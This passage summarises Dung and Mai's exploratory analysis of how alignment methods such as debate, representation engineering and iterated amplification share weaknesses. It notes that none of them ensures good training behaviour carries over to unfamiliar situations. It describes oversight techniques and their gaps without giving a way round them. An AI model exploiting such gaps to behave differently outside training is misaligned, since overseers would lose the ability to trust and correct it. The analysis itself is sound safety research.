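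Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It identifies shared weaknesses by argument and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so two methods that share a weakness in the analysis might rarely fail together in practice. Their list also has no separate entry for cases where a person leaves out an important sub-question or combines sound answers badly.

The most promising combination found was debate with representation engineering, which detects and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but neither can ensure that good behaviour in training continues in unfamiliar situations. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, so adding it would not help with this.
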